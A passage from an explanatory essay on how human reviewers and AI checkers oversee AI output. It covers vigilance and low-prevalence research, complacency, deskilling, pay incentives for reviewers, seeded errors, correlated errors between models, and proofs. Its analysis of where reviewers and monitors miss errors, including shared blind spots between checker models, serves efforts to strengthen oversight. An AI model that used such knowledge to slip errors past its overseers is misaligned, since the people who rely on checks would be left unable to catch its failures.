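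The team could instead review only the riskiest changes, such as those that touch payments, passwords or stored data. Suppose 10% of changes contain a serious defect, a 45-minute review catches 60% of these defects, and the riskiest 40% of changes contain 80% of them. The table uses these invented figures to show how this policy affects defects. Its last two rows show what happens if the agents produce twice as many changes with half the defect rate.

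| Changes per day | Share with a defect | Reviewed | Hours of review | Average wait | Defects that escape per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | All, 45 minutes each | 22.5 | 100 minutes | 1.2 |
| 30 | 10% | Riskiest 40%, 45 minutes each | 9 | under a minute | 1.6 |
| 30 | 10% | Riskiest 40%, 75 minutes each | 15 | 8 minutes | 1.1 |
| 60 | 5% | All, 45 minutes each | 45 | grows without limit | 1.2, with twice the reviewers |
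| 60 | 5% | Riskiest 40%, 45 minutes each | 18 | 13 minutes | 1.6 |

Reviewing only the risky changes cuts the work by 60% and lets about a third more defects escape. The third row assumes that the team uses some of the saved time to review each risky change for longer, and that this raises the catch rate to 80%. Fewer defects then escape than when the team reviews everything, with a third less work. That result depends on knowing which changes are risky. If the rating were no better than chance, 45-minute reviews of 40% of the changes would let 2.3 defects through each day, nearly twice as many as when the team reviews every change.

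When output doubles and the defect rate halves, the agents still produce three defective changes a day, but the team has to read 60 changes to find them. Catching each defect takes 25 hours of review instead of 12.5, and reviewing everything would take at least 12 developers. If the six developers kept their old pace, they could read 32 of the 60 changes. If they chose those at random, they would miss two defects a day, compared with 1.2 before the agents improved.

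## Do people still catch errors when errors are rare?

A developer who approves harmless commands for 17 hours, as in the earlier example, may no longer be paying attention when a dangerous one appears. Among cases that people review, the share that still end up wrong is

escaped errors = error rate × (1 − catch rate)

and the catch rate may itself fall as errors get rarer. Suppose an AI system's error rate falls from 10% to 1% while its reviewers' catch rate falls from 90% to 60%. Escaped errors then fall only from 1% of cases to 0.4%. The AI has gained a whole nine, but the finished work has gained 0.4 of one.

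The finished work can't get worse in this example, since only 1% of cases would be wrong even if the reviewers caught nothing. But if the reviewers had caught 99% of errors at first, only 0.1% of finished cases would have been wrong, and the drop to 60% would raise that to 0.4%.

A lower catch rate also increases the number of readers needed. If one reader catches 60% of errors, a second independent reader raises the total to 84% and a third to 94%. Getting back to 90% would take three readers per case instead of one, and more if they tend to miss the same errors.

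### Watching and searching

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long radar operators could watch a screen before they began to miss submarines. The psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial in one-second steps. They had to press a key whenever it jumped twice the usual distance, which happened twelve times in each half hour. In results published in 1948, they missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each of the next three.

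Older experiments on vigilance used brief signals, whereas in medical screening an image stays up until the expert moves on, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out. Reviewing AI output is more like screening, because the material doesn't vanish after a second. In a 2005 study of this kind of task by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Over 10,000 images, that would be 350 misses out of 5,000 targets in the first case and 30 out of 100 in the second, so misses would be only about 12 times rarer even though targets were 50 times rarer.

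Experts are also more likely to miss targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added test mammograms to radiologists' ordinary work, where cancer is rare, and the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When half of the mammograms showed cancer, they missed 12%. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% for airport baggage screeners, but it's unclear how much rarity contributed, because there is no comparison with the same screeners looking for common items. Drivers are also more likely to miss road hazards when hazards are rare, and *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect* reports that this is true even of the most dangerous ones.

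Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. People may give up the search sooner, demand stronger evidence before they report a target, or look less at the features that would reveal one. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) propose a simpler explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They asked 60 people to look for a T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10% of displays for some participants and 50% for others. After a quarter of the displays, they asked participants whether they had just been thinking about something else. Mind wandering accounted for most of the rare-target effect in the majority of their analyses. It can't be the whole explanation, because people took longer to answer that no target was present when their minds wandered, but answered faster when targets were rare.

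In some tasks, making targets rare causes few or no extra misses. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff let people correct their last answer, and most of the extra misses disappeared. Many of those misses were apparently slips by people who had got used to pressing the "no target" key. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe replied in 2009 that people frequently miss some types of rare target even when they can correct themselves.

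Changing the question people are asked can also remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people picked the item that most resembled the target, instead of deciding whether a target was there. Participants were as likely to find a rare target as a common one, but every image without a target produced a false alarm. When other researchers added a second step, in which people decided whether the item they had picked was a target, the effect came back.

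Skilled reviewers can also remain useful when the thing they are looking for is rare. In the Swedish screening trial described earlier, only about eight in a thousand women had cancer, and radiologists working without AI found 74% of the cancers.

### When the machine has already answered

A reviewer of AI output also sees the system's answer, which may affect what the reviewer notices. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh studied this in 1993 with a simple flight simulator. Participants steered and managed fuel while automation monitored the engine gauges, and they had to catch any fault it missed. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, they caught about 33% of its failures, a result psychologists call complacency. They caught about 82% when its reliability alternated between high and low.

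Participants became complacent only when they had other tasks to do. Those who only had to watch the gauges caught nearly all of the failures. Programmers who review an agent's changes between writing their own are therefore more at risk of complacency than dedicated reviewers. The experiment is weaker evidence about very reliable systems, because even its better automation missed one fault in eight.

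A widely cited study by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, then at Harvard, seems to show directly that better AI makes people careless. He had 181 professional recruiters judge 44 job applications for mathematical ability. Some worked alone, some with an AI that was right 75% of the time, and some with one that was right 85% of the time. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on each application. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, works out their accuracy from the working paper:

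| Help from AI | AI alone | Recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% |
| Weaker AI | 75% | 75.4% |
| Better AI | 85% | 74.4% |

Collins points out that recruiters with the better AI would have been right 85% of the time if they had always followed its advice. They lost more than ten points by overruling good advice, which conflicts with the usual reading that they fell "asleep at the wheel". The two AI groups differed by only one point in raw accuracy, and the difference became barely statistically significant on a measure that took account of the recruiters' confidence. The groups also read different descriptions of their AI, and the wording may have affected them. Collins doubts that the accuracy result would replicate but is more optimistic about the result on time and effort.

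Evidence that people follow wrong advice is stronger. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes a mammography experiment in which researchers deliberately gave readers some incorrect AI suggestions. Readers were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, inexperienced readers were right 19.8% of the time and very experienced ones 45.5%. The experiment didn't vary how often the AI was wrong, so it shows how wrong suggestions affect readers but not how the rarity of errors does.

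Pathologists did much better in a 2025 study, *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, missing 35 of 312 cancers while using AI. The AI was also wrong in 19 of the 35 misses, and these 19 came from only six cases. Pathologists working without AI had diagnosed four of the six correctly. The AI's confidence was low in all six, so a warning might have prevented some of the errors.

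People can also trust AI too little. In a study of several hundred radiologists, using an AI tool that outperformed about three-quarters of them did not improve their performance on average. Alex Moehring, one of the researchers, says in Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* that the radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight. They also treated it as independent of their own judgment, although both were based on the same scan.

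Surveys suggest that seeing errors makes people check more. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, clinicians who draft notes with AI reported verifying 70% of the content on average. Those who trusted the tools more checked less, and those who had seen errors before checked more. If so, people using a very reliable system would gradually check less because they would see fewer errors. But clinicians may be skipping the parts of a note that rarely go wrong.

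Some errors would escape even an alert reviewer. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) notes that a lawyer can look up each citation in an AI-written brief, but nothing in the brief points to a controlling case that the AI left out. The lawyer can find that case only by redoing the research. A reviewer who reads only the output therefore can't catch every error, however common or rare errors are.

### Skills that go unused

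*Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes a slower problem. Designers automate what they can and leave a person to take over when the automation fails. That person needs more skill than an ordinary operator, because something has already gone wrong, but gets less practice. Bainbridge thought the first people to supervise automated plants could manage because they had once run them by hand, but their successors would lack that experience. The most reliable systems might therefore need the most operator training.

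The most discussed recent evidence is a colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), which measured how often doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *The Institutional Window* (Bauer, 2026) reports that the detection rate was 28.4% before the doctors were exposed to AI assistance and 22.4% afterward. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The study was observational, so something else may have changed between the two periods, and Bauer notes that other researchers have disputed whether AI caused the decline.

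The study measured how well doctors find growths unaided, not how well they catch an AI's mistakes. The two skills are probably related. In the mammography experiment, when the advice was wrong, very experienced readers were more than twice as likely as novices to be right.

Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, also models how much practice people need. To keep their skill constant, they must work through a share of cases themselves, rather than approve the AI's answer, equal to

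h = γ ÷ (φπ + γ)

where γ is how fast skill fades, φ is how much people gain from each learning event, and π is the AI's failure rate. Bauer's illustrative figures for radiology, with a failure rate of 10%, give 92%. If the AI failed only 1% of the time and nothing else changed, the share would be 99%, and the AI would save hardly any work.

These numbers assume, implausibly, that people learn only from cases the AI gets wrong. A radiologist who reads a scan unaided and then learns the diagnosis gets practice whether or not the AI would have been right. If people also learn from cases the AI gets right, the share of cases they need to work through wouldn't have to rise as the AI improves. They would still need some practice, and an employer should count those hours as part of the cost of oversight.

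### Checking less on purpose

A falling catch rate isn't always a failure of attention. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who chooses how long to check each AI draft so as to minimize total time, including time lost later to errors that escape. In the main example, an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to fix and ten hours to deal with if it escapes. Lijo's formulas then give:

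| AI error rate | Time spent checking | Catch rate | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4 minutes | 58% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 50 seconds | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.1% | none | 0% | 0.1% |

Until the AI is good enough to use unchecked, improving it saves the worker time but doesn't change the quality of the finished work. That exact result depends on how the worker searches for errors. Lijo finds that if the worker stops at the first error, slightly more errors get through as the AI improves.

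The worker in this model knows the AI's true error rate. Suppose instead that the rate is 10% and the worker believes it is 1%. The worker then checks for 50 seconds, catches 15% of the errors and lets 8.5% of drafts through with a mistake. Each check is about 11 minutes shorter than if the worker knew the true rate, but the extra missed errors add 45 minutes per draft. Lijo tested this kind of misjudgment on AI reviewers, not people. When a reviewer was told that the drafting AI's error rate was a tenth of its true value, it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was told the true rate.

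*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models how such misjudgments affect workers who divide limited effort among projects. If workers judge the AI accurately, a better AI always improves the combined result. If they overrate it, they may cut their own effort so much that, over some range, a better AI makes the combined result worse. Underrating the AI slows the improvement but doesn't reverse it. A practical response is to tell reviewers the system's measured error rate, which the audits described earlier can supply.

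### The contracting paradox

Lijo's worker bears the losses from missed errors, but an employee usually doesn't, so an employer has to give employees another reason to check carefully. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argued in 2025 that this gets harder as AI improves, and called the problem the human–AI contracting paradox.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose an employer can't see whether an employee checks a case, but later learns whether the result was correct and pays a bonus if it was. Checking costs the employee effort worth c. It changes the result only if the AI made an error, which has probability p, and the check catches it, which has probability d. Checking therefore raises the chance of the bonus by p × d, and the employee will check only if

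bonus × p × d ≥ c

bonus ≥ c ÷ (pd)

If c is $1 and d is 0.9, the bonus must be at least $11 when the AI errs 10% of the time, $111 at 1% and $1,111 at 0.1%. The employer has to pay the bonus on nearly every case, because nearly every result is correct, so at a 0.1% error rate it spends about $1,111 per case to get $1 worth of checking.

A dollar of checking effort is worthwhile if an escaped error costs more than $1,111. But an employer who has to pay $1,111 per case will want the check only if an escaped error costs more than about $1.2 million. Between those amounts, review would be worthwhile but the employer wouldn't pay for it. At a 10% error rate, that range is only $11 to $122. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, a firm might rationally delay adopting the AI instead, use it without review and accept the failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

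In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version in which people can check more or less carefully. If pay rises linearly with the number of correct results, expected pay must grow at least in proportion to 1/p, as in the simplified version. They describe Bastani and Cachon's result as a special case of their theorem.

More complex schemes, such as a bonus for a perfect month, might cost less. Yin and colleagues prove that no scheme based only on the accuracy of results can avoid the problem entirely, but their lower limit on the cost of such schemes grows only with log(1/p) when the worker is indifferent to risk. Cutting the error rate from 10% to 0.1% triples log(1/p), while it multiplies 1/p by a hundred. The proof doesn't show that any scheme reaches that lower limit.

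The theorem also assumes that pay depends only on whether the final result was right. An employer who saves the AI's original answer can instead pay a bounty for each genuine error an employee finds. The bounty must still be $1,111 at a 0.1% error rate, but the employee collects it on only one case in 1,111, so the average cost is $1 per case. But an employee who checks 100 cases a day would have about a 14% chance of earning nothing in a month of 22 working days, and the employer would have to settle disputes over what counts as an error.

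The paradox is therefore a strong argument against one way of paying reviewers, but weaker evidence that review must become unaffordable. Most reviewers earn a wage, work under supervision and may care about doing the job well. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative warns that professional norms alone won't sustain attention when AI rarely fails. That is plausible, but the models assume that people dislike effort and do not measure how much professional pride offsets that dislike.

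*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who decide whether to do a task themselves or delegate it to AI, and how carefully to check the result. In the model, small differences in checking ability can make workers switch abruptly from careful review to none. An employer might therefore see no gradual decline before a team stops checking.

*Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) assumes that AI makes adequate work much easier but careful work only slightly easier. Employers then have to pay more to get careful work, and some redesign the job around adequate work at lower pay. *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (Colliard and Zhao, 2025) finds that better AI can raise workers' pay because it makes a project more likely to succeed even when they slack off, so employers must offer more to prevent slacking.

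### Seeded errors

An employer can make errors less rare by planting some. Many countries require airports to do this with Threat Image Projection, a system that adds the image of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag. Screeners who spot it are told at once that it was a test, and those whose monthly scores fall below a set standard have to retrain. Planting errors also lets the employer measure what share of them people catch. To measure this with real errors, the employer would have to find the ones that people missed.

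In theory, seeding errors also solves the pay problem. Yin and colleagues propose paying a bonus for each seeded error that a reviewer catches, so the size of the bonus doesn't depend on the AI's own error rate. If 5% of cases contain a seeded error and a check catches 90% of them, each check has a 0.05 × 0.9 = 4.5% chance of earning the bonus. To average $1 per check, the bonus has to be $1 ÷ 0.045, or about $22.

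| AI error rate | Bonus for each correct result | Average pay per case | Bonus for each seeded error caught | Average pay per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $11 | $11 | $22 | $1 |
| 1% | $111 | $111 | $22 | $1 |
| 0.1% | $1,111 | $1,111 | $22 | $1 |

If the seeded cases are extra work, the team needs about 5% more staff, plus someone to create the seeded errors and remove any that reviewers miss before they do harm.

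Seeding helped people find more targets in an experiment by Becker and colleagues, in which 102 students searched for a T among L-like shapes. In one block of 250 images, 10% contained a T. In another, the researchers added 50 images, all or half of which contained a T, and told the students after each added image whether a T had been there. The students then found more of the Ts in the ordinary images, with no significant increase in false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that an earlier experiment by Wolfe's group also improved detection with bursts of frequent targets, but that false alarms rose too. If an AI errs once in 1,000 cases, even a 1% false-alarm rate would mean about ten false alarms for every real error.

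Seeding mainly helps people find errors like the seeded ones. When Becker and colleagues' participants looked for both Ts and Os, the benefit for each letter depended on how often the planted images had contained it. Eye tracking showed that people looked more at shapes that resembled the letter they had seen most often, but didn't look at more of each image. Another experiment suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, not from the feedback alone.

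This is a serious limitation for long-tail errors, since nobody knows in advance what most of them look like. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing real mistakes that people have already corrected, which are also harder to recognize as tests. But once developers have fixed the faults that caused those mistakes, they become a poor guide to new ones. An employer that tests reviewers with old mistakes could therefore record an excellent catch rate even if reviewers are missing the errors the system makes now.

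### Rotation, first judgments and better warnings

Mackworth found that people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest kept up their early performance. Employers can get some of this benefit without hiring more staff by alternating review with other work. Rotation reduces tiredness, but the errors are just as rare for a rested reviewer. Prasanna Tambe, who hosted the Wharton discussion with Cachon and Moehring, raised a different kind of rotation, taking the AI away now and then so that people keep their skills.

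Another option is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the AI's. Experts in *EduPanel* (2026) rated teaching videos without help and then with an AI's ratings, some of which contained planted errors. They changed 21% of their ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right. Forming an opinion first may have protected them from bad advice, but it also seems to have kept them from using good advice. Their average error fell only from 0.76 to 0.68 points. About a quarter of the AI ratings were wrong, so the study doesn't show how well experts would catch rare errors. Making a judgment first also takes nearly as long as doing the task without AI, so it makes most sense for a sample of cases or for errors of omission, which a reviewer can't find any other way.

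Paying people for visible effort may not encourage the kind of effort that finds errors, though it sounds simpler. Becker and colleagues list several failed attempts to make people search more thoroughly. Making them wait before answering didn't eliminate the rare-target effect. Showing them which parts of the image they hadn't looked at didn't reduce it. Filming them improved detection overall, but the gap between rare and common targets remained. Rewards can help if they favor rare targets, but *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that how often a target appears matters more than the size of its reward.

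The effect of a bonus also depends on when people can earn it. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, paid 180 people to classify up to 30 distorted images with help from an AI. One group earned money only for correct answers. A second group earned half as much per correct answer, plus an equal bonus for each image they classified correctly without the AI. Some people in this group worked alone just to collect the bonus. A third group could earn a bonus twice as large, but only on images where the AI's confidence was low. People in the third group relied less on bad advice, and their results improved.

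That design works only if the AI's confidence shows where it is likely to fail. Similarly, Bastani and Cachon's work suggests that an AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others is easier to oversee than one that fails rarely and at random. In the earlier example, the 10,000 flagged cases contained 300 of the 1,000 errors, so reviewers find an error in about one of every 33 cases they check. By the same formula, the bonus for a correct result falls from $1,111 to $37.

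The other 700 errors are then even harder for people to find. They are spread over 990,000 cases, about one in 1,400, and only the auditors who check random samples will look for them. If those auditors miss 30% of the errors in their samples, as Wolfe's participants did with much more common targets, they will estimate a total of about 490 errors instead of 700. Employers should therefore seed errors in the audit as well as in the main review to correct the estimate.

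## Can machines take over the checking?

Seeded errors and better incentives can help human reviewers stay alert, but a second AI model doesn't get tired. It also costs little per case and can read everything. In the earlier example of a million cases a day with 1,000 errors, an operator needed ten thousand reviewers if its system flagged none of the errors. Suppose a second model reads every case, flags 90% of the errors and wrongly flags 1% of the sound cases. People then have to check 900 errors and 9,990 false alarms a day, which takes 109 reviewers. If the model wrongly flags only 0.1% of sound cases, 19 reviewers are enough.

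The number of staff needed therefore depends mainly on how many false alarms the second model raises. Errors escape when that model misses them, and adding a third model greatly reduces these escapes only if it catches many of the errors the second one misses.

### When two checkers miss the same errors

Suppose two checkers each catch 90% of errors. If their misses are independent, the second catches 90% of what got past the first, and 1% of errors get past both. But if the second misses 60% of what the first missed, 6% get past both.

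Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula:

missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of errors that each checker misses, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. For two checkers that each miss 10%, it gives:

| Correlation between misses | Errors that get past both | Gain from the second check |
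|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1 nine |
| 0.26 | 3.3% | 0.48 of a nine |
| 0.36 | 4.2% | 0.37 of a nine |
| 0.56 | 6% | 0.22 of a nine |
| 1 | 10% | none |

In one test on 15 open-weight models, Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families. Choosing a checker from another family barely helped, although the table predicts a noticeable benefit, because the models also differed in accuracy, which mattered more. Both models accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another method of reading the models' verdicts, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. An operator would do better to choose an accurate checker than one from a different family.

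The same problem arises between the model that does the work and the model that checks it. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) proposes measuring it by dividing the checker's miss rate on the first model's errors by its miss rate on errors planted independently. If a checker misses 10% of planted errors but 40% of the first model's, the ratio is 4. An operator who tested the checker only with planted errors would expect only a quarter as many errors to escape as actually do.

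### How similar are models' mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so they would have agreed 33% of the time by chance. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they had different developers.

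*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models, and harder questions explained little of it. It also found that AI judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%. But the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the test, where it was right 51% of the time and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

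Work from 2026 on newer models points the same way. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. The number of independent votes that a panel of k judges is worth is

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli measured φ at 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 2.6. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. That figure is high partly because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree.

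A majority vote can be less accurate than the best model in it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. But for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. If the operator sent every disagreement to a person, at most 1.6% of questions could have a wrong answer that nobody reviewed. People would also have to review many questions that the best model had already got right.

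Some errors may go uncaught no matter how many models check for them. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models tested failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, about twice as many as expected from the correlations between pairs of models. Some of those 17 may reflect faults in the answer key or the grading, given how good the best models are at mathematics.

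The results are more encouraging for programs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 people independently wrote the same missile-defense program. This time coding agents wrote 48 versions, which the researchers ran on a million inputs. At least two versions failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with 115 expected by chance. Many of the versions made the same mistake of using the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

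Even so, letting three versions vote cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Most of that gain came from outvoting one very bad version, which failed 10,469 times, while the other 47 averaged 173 failures. Voting protects much better against a mistake that one model makes than against a mistake that most of them make.

### AI reviewers on real code

CodeRabbit is an AI agent that comments on proposed changes to code. For *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026), Lin, Liang and colleagues collected 332,693 of its comments from 239 projects, up to September 2025. Developers replied to only 31,073. Of those, they accepted 36.4% and rejected 56.3%, and the rest started a discussion.

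The share of all comments that developers acted on is unknown. The accepted replies make up 3.4% of the total, but developers may have fixed many other problems without replying. They also have a particular reason to reply to wrong comments, because the tool learns from their feedback. If the 36.4% is typical, a developer has to read nearly three comments to find one worth acting on. That is still far less work than reading all the code, as long as the developer can safely skip the rest of the code.

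*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, July 2026) is a larger study of whether AI reviewers speed up code review. It covers 1.02 million pull requests in 207 projects, from before the projects used AI reviewers until February 2026. In projects that adopted AI reviewers gradually, the time to a decision fell by 2.5 days per thousand lines of code, from an initial 8.5. In projects that moved quickly to AI agents, it fell by 4.5 days, from 10.4. Projects that had relied heavily on earlier language-model reviewers saw no significant change.

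Time per thousand lines also falls when changes get bigger, and agents tended to review bigger changes. But the share of reviews that took more than two days fell as well, so some of the speedup is probably real.

Zhong and colleagues found no matching improvement in quality. Reviews involving AI had more warning signs, mainly because the same reviewer handled at least half of an author's changes. An AI reviewer that runs on every change will nearly always do that, so this is weak evidence that the reviews were worse. The study didn't measure how many defects reviewers found or missed.

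It didn't measure people's working time either, but the number of comments they wrote suggests that AI can increase or reduce that time. When an agent reviewed a change first, it usually posted a summary and a person answered with one short comment. One person replied, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me," and the project merged the change. When a language model joined a review that a person had started, people wrote a median of four comments, compared with two in reviews without AI. Where people do spend less time, it may be because they are checking less carefully.

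### A second opinion on posts

There is less public evidence on AI reviewers in moderation. In early 2025 Meta said it had started using language models to give a second opinion on some content before enforcing its rules. Meta also credits such models with a fall in nudity, but neither the statement nor the fall shows how many of the first system's mistakes a second model catches.

A second model might reduce the number of moderators TikTok would need to check its automated removals. By the earlier estimate, checking all 105 million in the EU would take about 1,460 moderators. If a second model flagged 60% of the 2.5 million wrong removals and 2% of the right ones, people would have about 3.6 million to check, which would take 49 moderators. The million wrong removals it missed would stand unless users complained.

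The same model would be much less useful for finding harmful videos that the software left up. If it wrongly flagged 2% of the roughly 35 billion videos uploaded in three months, people would have to review 700 million videos, enough work for about 19,000 moderators. The model would need a far lower false-alarm rate to replace people in this search.

### Is human code review redundant?

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus argues that AI agents should replace most human code review because they can already do everything it is for, including finding defects and explaining code to colleagues, at lower cost. In Monperrus's view, having people review agents' code won't work, because reviewers approve whatever looks right and still can't keep up. Review also takes 10–15% of developers' working hours at large organizations, and its benefit shrinks as agents catch more defects. Monperrus would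 keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code for which a named person must be legally accountable.

The evidence on complacency and queues supports the point about human reviewers well. But the weakness of human review doesn't show that agents would catch what people miss. Monperrus lists as open questions whether agents find more defects than people do, and whether one agent can reliably find another's mistakes. The proposed remedy for missed defects is to require several independent agents to agree, but the experiment with Ron and Baudry shows that agents' mistakes are far from independent.

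The argument about cost is easier to test on the invented team from earlier, whose agents make 30 changes a day, three of which have a serious defect. Suppose an AI reviewer catches 60% of the defects, and people then spend 45 minutes on each change and catch 60% of the rest.

| Changes people read | Hours per day | Extra defects caught per day | Hours per extra defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 40% | 9 | 0.58 | 16 |
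| Other 60% | 13.5 | 0.14 | 94 |

Few companies would spend 94 hours to catch one defect in routine code, but many would spend 16 hours to catch one in a payment system. So Monperrus is probably right about routine changes, and the exceptions for risky ones are essential. If people catch only 30% of the defects the AI missed, both figures double. Ghanem expects people to share fewer blind spots with a model than a second model would, but notes that they lose this independence if they read the model's verdict first.

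Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, argues the opposite for work such as patent examination and court filings. An AI checker makes mistakes, so its output needs checking too. If another AI does that, its output also needs checking, and the chain ends only with the person who is accountable. If that person approves the work because an unchecked AI passed it, they are certifying something that nobody has reviewed.

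Taken literally, this would also rule out human checkers, since they make mistakes too. Naito cites a court case in which invented precedents got past both a lawyer and the trial court. Organizations measure how good a checker is and decide whether that is good enough, rather than adding checkers forever. A person can be accountable for a checker's measured miss rate without reading every case, just as a factory manager is accountable for a gauge. The random audits described earlier can measure that rate.

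People have to do at least part of that audit. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overstate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they accept mistakes that they also make. Gorbett and colleagues suggest a partial test that needs no human answers, in which two models are asked whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether it is larger. If both models answer yes to both questions, they share an error. But the test misses a shared error if both models consistently answer that 61 is larger and not smaller.

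Naito's objection remains strong where a good average record isn't enough, either because a single error may be too harmful or because the person affected may have a right to human involvement. Under EU rules, for example, platforms can't use AI alone to decide the complaints they receive.

### Proofs and exact tests

Naito excludes work that a computer can check mechanically. For that work, the chain of checkers can end without a person judging each result. An exact test, which compares a program's output with a known right answer, doesn't depend on anyone's judgment, but it covers only the inputs that someone tried. All 48 programs in Ron and colleagues' experiment had passed 200 such tests, but 21 failed at least once in the million further runs. By the rule of three, 200 clean tests show only that a program fails less than 1.5% of the time.

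A formal proof can show that a program has a certain property for every input. Someone states the property in a precise language, and a person or an AI writes the proof. A small, trusted program called a proof checker then checks each step against the rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step is wrong. An AI that fails 99 times out of 100 can therefore still be useful, because its failures waste computing time but don't go undetected.

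Such proofs have traditionally taken too much expert work for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. AI that writes the proofs could make them practical for many more programs.

A proof covers only the property someone chose to prove. For example, a proof might show that a program can't crash with a memory error, as long as the program does one thing at a time and its inputs stay below a set size. That rules out a dangerous kind of fault but doesn't show that the program calculates the right answers. Proofs also rest on assumptions about things outside the code. Ghanem notes that seL4's proof assumes the compiler, hardware and start-up code work correctly.

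The refund bug described earlier shows why people must still decide what to prove. A proof that the refund code never crashes would be valid even though the code mishandles purchases from the previous year. To catch the bug, someone would have to know the shop's refund policy and ask for a proof that every customer gets back the right amount, whatever the purchase date. An AI can also draft the statement to be proved, but if it has misunderstood the policy, it may produce a valid proof of the wrong statement.

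Ron and colleagues found a small example of this problem. Their specification left open which of two equivalent ways of measuring an angle to use, and rounding made the two give different results in very close cases. The tests passed one and failed the other, but only someone who knew what the program was for could tell which was right.

### What people still have to do

Ghanem argues that people must keep three responsibilities: deciding what a system should do, answering for it, and being able to stop it. None of them requires a person to approve every action. The work this leaves depends on how exactly a machine can check the result:

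| Kind of work | What machines can do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Moderation | Read every post and recheck removals | Write the rules, label new examples, supervise complaints and audit samples |
| Routine code | Review every change | Say what the change should do and audit samples |
| High-risk code | Review first and find many of the defects | Read the change, approve it and answer for it |
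| Code with a proof | Check every step of the proof | Choose the property and judge whether the assumptions hold |

Proofs could reduce repeated review the most. If an agent rewrites a library with a proven property, the new version needs a new proof, but people don't have to reconsider the property unless the library's purpose or the proof's assumptions have changed. Proofs can't reduce review of moderation decisions in this way, because a computer can't prove that a post is a joke.

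## Does more reliable AI need fewer overseers in total?

Proofs, second models and better confidence scores all reduce the human work on an average case. The total also depends on how many cases there are:

total work = number of cases × review rate × handling time

If the number of cases grows tenfold while the review rate falls to a quarter, reviewers have 2.5 times as much work (10 × ¼). An operator can therefore need fewer reviewers per case every year and still need more reviewers in total.

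| Number of cases | Review rate | Handling time | Total work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | a quarter | unchanged | 2.5 times |
| 10 times | a quarter | doubled | 5 times |
| 10 times | a tenth | unchanged | unchanged |
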